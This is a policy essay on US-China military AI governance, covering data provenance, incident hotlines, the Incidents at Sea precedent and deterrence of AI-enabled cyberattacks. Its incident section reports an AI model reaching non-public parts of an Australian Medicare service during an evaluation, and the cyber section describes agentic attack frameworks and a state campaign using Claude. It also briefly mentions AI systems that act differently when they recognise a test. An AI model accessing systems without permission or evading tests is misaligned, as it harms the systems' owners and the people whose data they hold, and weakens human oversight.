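Anyone who receives a dataset needs to know where it came from. Suppose a program learns to identify fighters from images of a region where only fighters carry guns. If an army then uses the program where farmers also carry guns, it will mark farmers as fighters, even though every label in the dataset was correct.

In *Bytes and Battles* (2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément use this kind of example to argue for military data governance, meaning rules for how armed forces collect, label, protect, pass on and delete data. They write that a dataset's owner should be able to say who collected it, why and how; who has changed it since; whether anyone has sold it, and on what terms; which country's laws apply; and whether anyone has already used it to train another model.

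Answers to such questions could have prevented the navy's problem. Stanley-Lockman suggested that military standards might require developers to document the lighting conditions of their training images. If the supplier had recorded that it took 97 percent of its photographs in clear weather, a careful buyer would have asked how the system performed in haze before installing it.

Afina and Grand-Clément make several proposals:

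- Standards would require suppliers to explain why they gathered data, where it came from and how they altered it.
- Agreements on data exchange would cover government departments and private companies, and would prevent a contractor from locking an army's data into its own service.
- Common benchmarks and red-team exercises would test datasets as well as finished models.
- Each government would make particular people responsible for military data, perhaps under a chief AI data officer.
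- A neutral platform, for example at the UN, would let governments exchange lessons on all of this.

The proposals are sensible, but governments have done much less than they recommend. Afina and Grand-Clément compared the military data strategies of Canada, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, and reported that only a minority of states had published such a strategy. Even the two newest, the American and Dutch strategies of 2023, left some basic policies unwritten, including rules on data labelling. The EU's AI Act won't fill the gap, because it generally excludes military systems.

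Military alliances have more experience with standards. NATO has agreed formats for images and data links, and in 2017 and 2018 it improved its security labels to cover whether data are intact and available, as well as how secret they are. Stanley-Lockman found that members had more difficulty putting these standards into practice at home than agreeing on them.

Rivals could adopt a common standard without exchanging any data. The American and Chinese navies could each require suppliers to fill in the same form about the weather, lighting and location in which training images were taken, and keep the completed forms secret. Neither would learn anything about the other's cameras, but both would be more likely to notice if they had trained a classifier only on images from sunny days. This is a coordination problem with little temptation to cheat, since a navy that leaves the form blank mostly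 harms itself. But the benefit is modest, because a standard form would not show either navy that the other is being careful.

### Why the Geneva talks stalled

The United States and China met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a meeting on military applications that went wrong because the delegations didn't match. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. The discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

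MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that both governments should send senior officials and experts together. In July 2026 they worried about a repeat because of a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. Someone that senior could give Chinese engineers permission to speak but could not replace them.

The mismatch between the delegations may also have reflected different aims. Beijing sent diplomats rather than people who run tests, which suggests that it wanted to discuss something other than test methods. China's foreign ministry said after the meeting that it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, which include limits on the sale of advanced chips. If those restrictions were Beijing's main concern, better-matched delegations would be of limited help.

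### Exchange, red lines or limits

MacCarthy and Schonander propose that, in the new talks, technical specialists from both governments meet regularly to explain how they find and reduce particular risks. Neither side would adopt a safety measure in return for a concession. The first topics would be AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI whose mistakes could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. The agenda would exclude chip controls, China's preference for freely downloadable models and Chinese access to the best American models.

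Most of that list concerns general-purpose AI rather than weapons, but the methods would often apply to both. For example, a good way to measure how often a model gives mistaken advice about a power station would also be useful for testing a model that advises an air-defence crew.

According to MacCarthy and Schonander, two other analysts want the talks to go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the goals should include safety agreements that would probably put some limits on Chinese AI development in return for "modest" limits on American AI. He would keep the talks separate from American chip controls, which he wants to tighten. Paul Triolo, a technology industry analyst, does not expect arms control, but he thinks the talks could produce a crisis mechanism and agreed red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biological risks, autonomous military escalation,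 the theft of models and use by third parties.

The great advantage of McGuire's approach is that limits can change a government's behavior against its wishes. Explaining a test method will never persuade an army to slow down its targeting if speed wins battles. But limits on AI development need verification methods that mostly don't exist yet, and a country that is behind in AI has little reason to accept them. Chinese negotiators would also notice that the constraints are "modest" only for the United States.

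Triolo's red lines would not limit what either country builds, so they ought to be easier to accept. But the two governments would still need to define "autonomous military escalation". As with "major military actions" after Shenzhen, they could agree on the words while disagreeing about nearly every case.

Besides the lack of trust that worries MacCarthy and Schonander, a lack of data is a reason to start with an exchange. At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He answered, "The short answer is no." *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives two of his reasons: the governments see the risks differently, and they lack the data that such negotiations require. Engineers who compared test results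 would produce some of that data. For example, governments can't sensibly negotiate a maximum error rate for target recognition before agreeing how to measure it.

Politics can still disrupt talks that are described as an exchange. China could walk out of a technical meeting over Taiwan as easily as it broke off the nuclear talks. But some exchanges survive much worse conflicts. In their 2024 article, Shoker and colleagues point out that Russia had kept sending the United States information about its missile launches despite the war in Ukraine. Russia probably did so because a launch notice protects the country that sends it by making the other side less likely to mistake a test for an attack.

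By the time of the Brookings event, the two governments had chosen something close to the modest option. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, they agreed during Xi's state visit to the United States in late September to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommended "selective sharing", in which each side starts by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, instead of negotiating a list of what it must disclose. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested comparing ways to test AI systems that behave differently once they recognise a test.

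If the dialogue takes up military systems, misidentified airliners would be a good first subject. Neither government wants to shoot one down, the photographs are public, and each navy could run the other's test at home and keep its score secret.

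## Reporting AI incidents and talking in a crisis

Testing software in haze would prevent some accidents, but no test finds every fault. When a system misbehaves near a foreign border, its owner has to explain what happened before the other government concludes that an attack has begun. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 would carry such explanations, but by early December neither government had announced that it was working.

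### What a warning has to contain

Suppose a navy loses contact with an AI-piloted drone, which turns towards a neighbouring country 150 kilometres away. At 200 kilometres an hour it will arrive in 45 minutes. The neighbour's radar operators can see it coming but have no idea why. A useful warning might read:

> One of our reconnaissance drones stopped following our commands at 03:10. It is unarmed and alone, and will reach your coast at about 03:55. We did not order this flight and cannot recall the drone. You may shoot it down. We will send our next message at 03:25.

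The navy can send this warning in time only if the two governments have already settled several things, starting with what triggers it. If the trigger is just "serious incidents", a duty officer may spend half an hour debating what counts as serious. A better trigger is something the officer can observe, such as a military drone escaping its operator's control within 200 kilometres of the other country. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or "other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The word "unexplained" is useful for AI incidents because engineers may need weeks to work out why the software failed.

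Someone with authority to send the message also has to be on duty at all hours. If the duty officer must first find a minister, most of the 45 minutes will be gone. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this in the late 1980s by opening Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange notices around the clock in agreed formats. Their 1963 hotline carried text rather than voice, which made mistranslation less likely.

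The neighbour can immediately check the drone's reported position, speed and direction on its own radar, but it can't check that the drone is unarmed. The permission to shoot is more convincing than the claim that the drone is unarmed, because an attacker who gave it would be inviting the neighbour to destroy its weapon.

After that, the neighbour should acknowledge the message and say what it intends to do, and the navy should send a fuller account once it has one. The agreement should also specify that sending a warning is not an admission of legal fault, because otherwise the navy's lawyers will want to review the warning before it is sent.

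### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue of 2026 in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the two governments announced the continuing dialogue and the incident channel in nearly identical texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and Beijing "in November". The White House also reported that both sides would use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text kept "AI".

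Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

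The negotiators seem to have run out of time. A person involved on the Chinese side said that both countries had left the specifics for November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account of China's state broadcaster. The commentary says they still had to settle which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report. It also argues that without reports, nobody can build a record of cases and learn from it how the risks change.

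Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. That counts as the November dialogue if "the next exchange" meant the leaders' own meeting, as IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) assumed. But the two presidents are unlikely to have settled practical details such as who would answer a call in a crisis. Officials probably either did not meet separately or met without announcing it. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month, and neither government had announced a session by early December. BigGo Finance reported that, three days before the summit, Washington tightened its limits on chip sales to China, which probably made a meeting of officials harder to arrange.

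There is just as little evidence about the channel. On November 10, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Since then neither government has announced an opening date, a test message or a real warning.

A third promise was that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's bulletin *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the Chinese statement light on details. Officers from both sides met in Washington on November 2 and 3 and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Церковный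 wrote in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, that talks on the memorandum were moving slowly because of divisions within the Trump administration. The negotiators hoped to finish before the Shenzhen summit, but it passed without a signing, and neither side had announced one by early December.

The AI channel grew out of trade talks and its main American spokesman is the Treasury secretary, while defence officials are negotiating the memorandum. An incident involving a stray naval drone could be handled through either arrangement, or through neither if each office assumes that the other will call.

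### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The best model for an agreement on military AI incidents is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. In the 1960s, their warships followed each other, cut across each other's bows and aimed guns at each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. A year later, a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier and crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew.

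The two navies negotiated a remedy themselves, and their chiefs signed it in Moscow in May 1972. Its main rules are simple:

- Ships follow the international rules against collisions and stay out of the other side's formations.
- A ship that is shadowing another keeps far enough away not to "embarrass or endanger" it.
- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missiles or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and do not shine searchlights at a ship's bridge.
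- Ships signal their manoeuvres when close together, and warn of submarines exercising nearby.
- Pilots approach with caution and do not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy had or where they sailed. It also set no minimum distance, although the Soviet side wanted one. A fixed distance would have encouraged arguments about whether a ship had come within 450 metres or 550.

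After an incident, each navy sent its complaint through the naval attachés at the embassies. Once a year, officers from both sides met to review the complaints, using photographs, film and ships' logs. Because the meetings were private, an admiral could admit that a captain had behaved badly without the press reporting it. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which ended many other contacts.

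Sean Lynn-Jones reported in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s. The agreement was also severely tested in October 1973, when the two navies had about 150 ships in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war. Soviet crews broke some of the rules by practising attacks on American carriers, but the fleets avoided a serious collision.

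The drop of about 60 percent is encouraging but not conclusive. The navies kept the counts themselves and decided what was serious. Relations also improved in the early 1970s for other reasons, though they were poor again by 1983, when the numbers were still low. The agreement could not stop a collision that a government wanted. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

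For ordinary encounters, though, the rules had two advantages. A captain could see a violation immediately, so there was almost no delay before discovery, which does so much damage in the repeated game. The two navies also followed each other daily, so a captain who harassed an American ship could expect the same treatment the next day.

### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have copied much of this on paper. They have held regular maritime safety talks under a 1998 agreement, and in 2014 they adopted non-binding rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships, which they extended to aircraft in 2015. The talks continued in November 2026, when officers met in Shanghai and reviewed how both sides had applied the rules that year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Global Times'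 *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they also agreed on topics for 2027.

In October 2023, however, the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. This is one side's count, and China blames American spying near its coast. Still, it suggests that rules and meetings are not enough to prevent such encounters.

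One reason may be that American ships and aircraft patrol near China far more often than Chinese ones patrol near California. Rules that make close encounters safer therefore mostly protect American patrols, which Beijing wants to stop. Chinese officials have compared such rules to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. Soviet admirals had less reason to think this way, because their own ships followed American carriers.

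China has also ignored or refused American calls during crises. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach somebody in authority. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained that the hotline had rung "in an empty room for hours upon hours". In February 2023, after an American jet had shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin.

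Higher-level contacts stop and restart as political relations change. Austin spoke with his Chinese counterpart in April 2024 (Robertson, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, 2024), but the counterpart declined to meet him that November (Robertson, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, 2024). Refusing to talk is one way Beijing protests. A Chinese officer may also be unable to say anything until the party leadership has decided what happened.

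An AI channel could avoid part of this problem by using written messages, which a duty desk can receive and acknowledge without anyone deciding whether the two countries should be talking. Operators of the Moscow hotline tested it every hour, with the Americans sending passages of literature. If an American-Chinese desk exchanged test messages once a day, each side would know before a crisis whether the other had stopped responding.

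### Two vessels with nobody aboard

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in *AI and International Stability* (2021), proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would give states common rules for how autonomous vehicles behave near other forces, and ways to signal intentions and discuss incidents. They also suggested marking vehicles to show how autonomous they are. The 1972 rules rely on a captain who can see the other ship, radio it and reconsider, but an autonomous boat may have nobody to do these things.

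A shared rule to turn right would get two uncrewed patrol boats from rival navies, A and B, past each other safely. What happens next could still go badly:

1. Boat B has orders to shadow foreign military vessels, so it turns and follows boat A at a distance of 800 metres.
2. Boat A has orders to challenge anything that follows it for five minutes. It broadcasts a spoken warning.
3. Boat B has no crew to hear the warning, and its software does not process speech. It keeps following.
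4. Boat A treats the silence as hostile and starts jamming boat B's radio.
5. Boat B loses its link to shore. Its software treats jamming at close range as the start of an attack, and it opens fire.

Engineers could defend each of these instructions separately. Neither navy planned to fight, and testing either boat alone might never reveal the problem. An officer aboard B would probably have answered the radio, or at least questioned whether the jamming justified starting a war.

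An agreement could break this chain in several places. Both boats could broadcast, in a standard digital format, that they have no crew and how to contact a duty officer on shore. On receiving B's broadcast, Boat A would send a digital warning instead of a useless spoken one, and B would be programmed to respond by moving two kilometres away. Both navies could forbid jamming as a response to being followed. If the boats still collided or fired, each shore station would message the other within ten minutes and preserve its boat's recordings for the next annual review.

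Checking these promises would not require either navy to reveal its code. But a predictable boat is easy to exploit. If B always retreats when A sends a warning, A can drive it out of an entire strait. A sensible rule would limit how often a boat has to give way, or pass the dispute to the shore officers after the first retreat.

Removing the crew also makes harassment less risky. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and then hit its propeller, even though the 1972 agreement was still in force, and the drone crashed. A pilot might have been less willing to do this to a crewed aircraft. Austin spoke to his Russian counterpart by phone the next day, whereas he had been unable to reach his Chinese counterpart about the balloon.

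### When a company learns first

The drone and the patrol boats belong to navies, which can usually tell when one of their machines has gone missing. AI incidents can also begin inside a private company. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

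A channel between governments would have done little to speed this up. The company first has to notice the breach, then tell its own government, which then tells the foreign one. A hotline shortens only the last step. If the first two steps take 80 days and the last takes two days, cutting the last to ten minutes still leaves Australia waiting 80 days. In this case the fastest solution was for OpenAI to contact Australian officials itself.

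The case would have been more dangerous if the portal had belonged to the Chinese government. Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to American servers and suspected an intelligence agency, because the victim of a break-in cannot easily tell a company's wayward AI agent from one run by spies. If they had used the channel to ask about the intrusion, an American official who had heard nothing from OpenAI would have honestly denied any knowledge of it, and when the truth came out, Chinese officials would have had good reason to think the denial was a lie.

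OpenAI might also hesitate to call Beijing directly, because it would have to admit to what Chinese law would treat as a break-in and perhaps hand over details of its model. A government channel would help, but only if companies have to report to their own government first. A 2025 California law gave large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if someone's life was in immediate danger. It defined these incidents largely by deaths and injuries or by catastrophic risk, so a breach like the Australian one might not have qualified.

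A better rule would require a company to tell its own government within a day of finding out that one of its models has entered a foreign government's computers without permission. The official on duty also needs an honest answer for the first few hours, such as "We did not order this, and we are asking our companies." EconoTimes summarises Bessent's description of the channel as covering serious incidents that involve either country's models. That appears broad enough to include such cases, but the published texts do not make clear whether it does.

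### False warnings and silence

An attacker could also use the channel to falsely report that its drones had malfunctioned, then strike while the defenders were still reading the message.

A warning should reassure the defenders more when attackers rarely send false ones and navies that have lost a drone usually send real ones. Suppose a government sees a drone approaching and thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an attack. If navies that have really lost a drone send a warning 90 percent of the time, and attackers send a false one 30 percent of the time, a warning lowers the chance of an attack to about 8 percent. That helps, but the risk is still too high to switch off the air defences.

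The defenders don't have to believe the warning. If it includes permission to shoot down the drone, they are as safe as before, and they have a reason to stop there instead of bombing the base it came from. They should give the sender the benefit of the doubt about one drone, but ignore a message that 300 drones have malfunctioned at once and all turned towards the capital.

With the same numbers, silence raises the chance of an attack from 20 percent to 64 percent, because a navy with an innocent explanation would probably have sent it. This makes an unreliable channel dangerous. If Beijing's desk often fails to send warnings for political reasons, but American officers believe that it always sends them, they will take a missing warning as a sign of war. If they instead know that China warns them of only half its accidents, silence raises the chance to just 26 percent. The daily test messages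 would also help officers judge how much silence means.

Governments also have reasons to stay silent. After the explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for almost three days. Workers at a Swedish power plant found radioactive particles on the morning of April 28, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. Five months later, states opened for signature a convention that requires prompt notice of nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross a border. The notice must include the time, place and nature of the accident. Under the convention, reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

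A government deciding whether to report an AI incident faces a similar choice. Let *q* be the chance that the other side notices the incident by itself, *L* the harm if it then suspects an attack, and *s* the cost of admitting what happened, in embarrassment and exposed weaknesses. Reporting makes sense if

qL > s

If being mistaken for an attacker would be ten times as harmful as admitting the incident, the government should report whenever the chance of discovery exceeds 10 percent. The chance is well above that for a drone heading toward a coast full of radars. It might not be for a software agent that entered a server, copied nothing and left, and the government will be tempted to stay silent in the hope that nobody checks the logs.

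The two governments can reduce *s* by keeping reports confidential and leaving out technical details, much as the admirals kept their annual reviews private. Neither can force the other to report an intrusion that nobody else has seen, so the channel is most likely to carry warnings about drones, ships and aircraft that the other side is already watching. These are also the incidents most likely to lead to shooting within the hour.

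## Deterring AI-enabled cyberattacks

An incident channel helps when both governments want to avoid conflict. A government that plans to break into another country's power grid will not send a warning, so the other country has to deter it by persuading it that the attack isn't worth carrying out. Unlike an agreement, deterrence doesn't need the opponent's consent, so a government can threaten sanctions or fix security flaws in its hospitals' software.

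### Four ways to discourage an attack

The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), describes four ways to discourage an attack. Suppose a foreign intelligence service is thinking about cutting off a country's electricity for a day:

- **Punishment.** The country threatens to impose costs afterwards, such as sanctions, criminal charges, a cyberattack in return or bombing.
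- **Denial.** The country makes the attack unlikely to succeed, for example by fixing flaws in its software, or makes it pointless by keeping spare transformers so that the power returns within an hour.
- **Entanglement.** The attacker would hurt itself, because its own exporters and banks do business with the victim.
- **Norms.** Other governments would condemn the attack, and the damage to the attacker's reputation would outweigh the gain.

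Deterrence by punishment requires the victim to know who attacked, and deterrence by norms also requires this to some extent. Denial and entanglement can discourage even an attacker who expects to remain anonymous. But entanglement does little to restrain North Korea, which has few economic ties to lose. Some scholars count only punishment and denial as deterrence, but Nye considers this dispute mainly semantic.

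A state can punish a cyberattack without launching one itself. Nye cites the analyst Martin Libicki's ladder of responses, which runs from diplomatic and economic measures through cyber operations to physical and finally nuclear force. A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable only if the cyberattack is catastrophic.

A victim can punish even an unknown attacker by publishing the attacker's code. Software makers can then repair the flaw it exploited, and the attacker loses a tool that may have been expensive to develop. AI probably weakens this punishment by making it cheaper to find another flaw.

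### When an attack pays

A simple model shows how these methods can substitute for each other. Let *s* be an attack's chance of success, *B* the attacker's gain if it succeeds, and *c* the cost of trying. Let *a* be the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker, and *R* the harm that the punishment does. An attack pays if

sB − c > aR

The left side is what the attacker expects to gain after expenses, and the right side is the punishment it expects. The numbers below are illustrative, with *B* set at 100 throughout:

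| Situation | s | c | R | Deterrence needs *a* above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker without AI | 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Attacker with AI | 0.7 | 2 | 100 | 0.68 |
| Attacker with AI, better defence | 0.4 | 2 | 100 | 0.38 |
| Attacker with AI, double punishment | 0.7 | 2 | 200 | 0.34 |

In this example, AI raises the chance of punishment needed for deterrence from 40 to 68 percent. This is hard to achieve because the victim must both identify the attacker and decide to act. If investigators succeed 80 percent of the time, a government would have to punish half of the attackers it identified to deter those without AI, and 85 percent to deter those with it.

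Better defence solves the problem by reducing the attacker's chance of success to 0.4. Doubling the punishment appears to work slightly better, but harsher threats are less credible. If a government is half as likely to carry them out, the expected punishment *aR* stays the same.

Some attackers, such as criminals in a country that will not extradite them, hardly fear punishment. Only denial can deter them, and it works only if *sB* is below *c*. The defence would have to stop 90 percent of attempts without AI, when an attempt costs 10, and 98 percent if AI lowers that cost to 2.

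False accusations also weaken deterrence. Suppose a government that does not attack still has a 0.10 probability of being blamed and punished for someone else's attack. Attacking then raises its risk of punishment only from 0.10 to *a*, so *a* must be above 0.50 to deter the attacker without AI and above 0.78 to deter the one with it. Investigators who avoid blaming the innocent therefore strengthen deterrence and prevent unjust retaliation.

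Real attackers don't know these numbers and may misjudge them. Attackers are also often organisations whose members disagree. Nye gives the example of Iran, where the Revolutionary Guards and the foreign ministry may have very different ideas of an acceptable risk.

### What AI changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient, and make attacks more frequent and intense. That November the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. The model did most of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions.

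By the following autumn, such tools were no longer unusual. In early November 2026, British officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, including more than a thousand that Linux kernel developers had patched in one month. The officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

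Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that guide an AI model through a break-in. Developers originally built these programs so that organisations could test their own security. Attackers run them on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. One framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission.

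On December 5 the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. It reported campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The attackers' software can handle several stages of an intrusion, from scouting a network to removing data. It quickly rewrites requests that fail and tries any passwords it finds. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify those responsible or announce any arrests.

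Most of this evidence concerns the model's cost *c*. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The frameworks are fast, thorough and cheap to run in large numbers, so they can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years. That also raises *s* against careless organisations. But the NCSC thought that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, so the defender can still do a lot to lower *s*.

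"A marked rise" is vague, and part of the rise may reflect easier detection. The NCSC describes the current frameworks as noisy, which makes them easy to spot, though later versions may be stealthier. Quiet attacks that use AI more skilfully may be missing from the reports.

Vendors are also using AI to find and fix flaws faster than before, but David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. A likely reason is that mistakes do more harm to the defender. An attacking program can try again after a failed attempt, but a defensive program that wrongly disconnects a hospital's servers causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. Patches also don't help machines that nobody updates. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a summary of a lecture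 by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, includes the agency's forecast that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

### Finding out who did it

Attackers can route an operation through servers in several countries, hire criminals to carry it out, or plant clues that point to someone else. Investigators try to identify them by comparing network records, code and intelligence from human sources, which takes time. First impressions can be badly wrong. After hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but in 2015 the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

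Nye argues that attribution is a matter of degree, and that the certainty required depends on the audience. A government deciding whether to retaliate can use secret intelligence. The attacker knows what it did but not how much the victim can prove, so it may be deterred by evidence that would not stand up in court. The public wants to see proof, but providing it can expose intelligence sources. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it initially withheld much of its evidence, and many technical experts were sceptical. Their doubts eased after the press reported that American spies had access to North Korean networks, but the report exposed a valuable source.

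Off-the-shelf AI tools probably make attribution harder. An intelligence service that writes its own malicious code may leave a recognisable style, but both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, according to The Record's reporting on the NCSC. The FBI tells organisations to look for the word "artex" in network records and for accounts created within seconds. These clues can identify the tool but not the person using it. Attackers can also replace a telltale label with a harmless-looking one such as "authorized", and the internet addresses they use may later pass to innocent customers.

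The effect also depends on where the model runs. Anthropic could investigate the 2025 campaign because the hackers used its service, which gave it records of what they asked Claude to do. Hackers who run an open model on their own computers leave no such records with a company.

Even good attribution is not enough to deter attacks. According to Computer Weekly, Horne said that hostile states were behind three quarters of the past year's cyberattacks on Britain's critical infrastructure, and that his agency had managed 200 incidents affecting that infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. If British investigators can trace so many attacks to states and the attacks continue, the punishment must be too mild, too rare or too slow to outweigh what those states gain.

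### Thresholds and shared evidence

Deterrence and agreements can support each other. For example, a government can publicly declare what will trigger a response. It might announce that it will treat any operation that cuts off power to a hospital as an armed attack, whether a person or a program carried it out. It can do this without a rival's agreement, and the rival then knows the threshold. If both governments declare similar thresholds, they have a basis for negotiation.

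Attackers can operate just below a precise threshold. If a government says it will respond to power cuts of an hour or more, a 50-minute cut looks safe to an attacker. A vague threshold avoids this problem, but a rival may cross it by mistake. A sensible compromise is for the government to be precise about the targets where an attack would do the most harm, and leave open how it would respond to lesser attacks.

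Allies could also adopt shared attribution standards, agreeing in advance to impose joint sanctions when two independent kinds of evidence, such as network records and intercepted conversations, point to the same government. This would shorten the argument after an attack and reduce false accusations. It would also raise *R*, because joint sanctions hurt more than one country's sanctions. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* makes the related argument that holding states accountable for breaking agreed norms, including through collective punishment, contributes to deterrence.

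Rivals are unlikely to accept each other's secret evidence. They could still agree to preserve records after an attack and answer requests for forensic help. An attacker might agree and then stall, but stalling would at least give other governments a reason to be suspicious.

Threats have sometimes helped to produce a promise to limit hacking. The United States complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing commercial secrets, while China refused to treat this differently from ordinary spying. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese officers, and China responded by boycotting a joint cyber committee. In the summer of 2015 Washington signalled that sanctions might follow. That September, Xi accepted the distinction between commercial theft and ordinary spying, and promised President Obama that China would not steal intellectual property for economic advantage. Nye credited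 public shaming and the threat of sanctions, but was cautious about whether China's behaviour had changed as much as its words.

AI may be creating a similar pressure. In May 2026 Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials were initially sceptical of Mythos, an Anthropic model with formidable hacking abilities that the company released only to a limited group. They came to worry that American firms would keep such tools from China while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure remained exposed. Nobody had made a specific threat, but Lee thought this worry gave Beijing a real incentive to discuss misuse, escalation and crisis communication.

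### Whether cyber deterrence has worked

Warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" date from the 1990s, but no cyberattack has yet done damage on that scale. In the best-known attacks that Nye lists, traffic floods disrupted Estonia's internet for several weeks in 2007, malicious code destroyed about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, and hackers cut power to some 225,000 Ukrainian customers for three to six hours in 2015.

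This could mean that deterrence prevented the worst attacks. It could also mean that such attacks are difficult, because attackers rarely understand a foreign network well enough to predict the result, or that no capable government has wanted to carry one out. Jon Lindsay, whom Nye quotes, believes that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else."

Datasets of cyber disputes broadly fit his view. In *Cyber War versus Cyber Reality* (2015), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness collected publicly known incidents between rival states, rated their severity, and examined how relations between the states changed afterwards. Most incidents were mild, and they rarely led to a military response. But researchers can count only public incidents, and a threat that deters an attack leaves no incident to count. The cases also predate AI agents.

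Crisis wargames let researchers observe decisions that have no real-world precedent. Jacquelyn Schneider studied games at the US Naval War College in which experts and officials played national leaders facing an escalating conflict. The players were reluctant to launch cyberattacks before the shooting started, and they seldom answered a cyberattack with bombs. But in later games that Schneider ran with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, teams that could hack the enemy's nuclear command were often tempted to do it.

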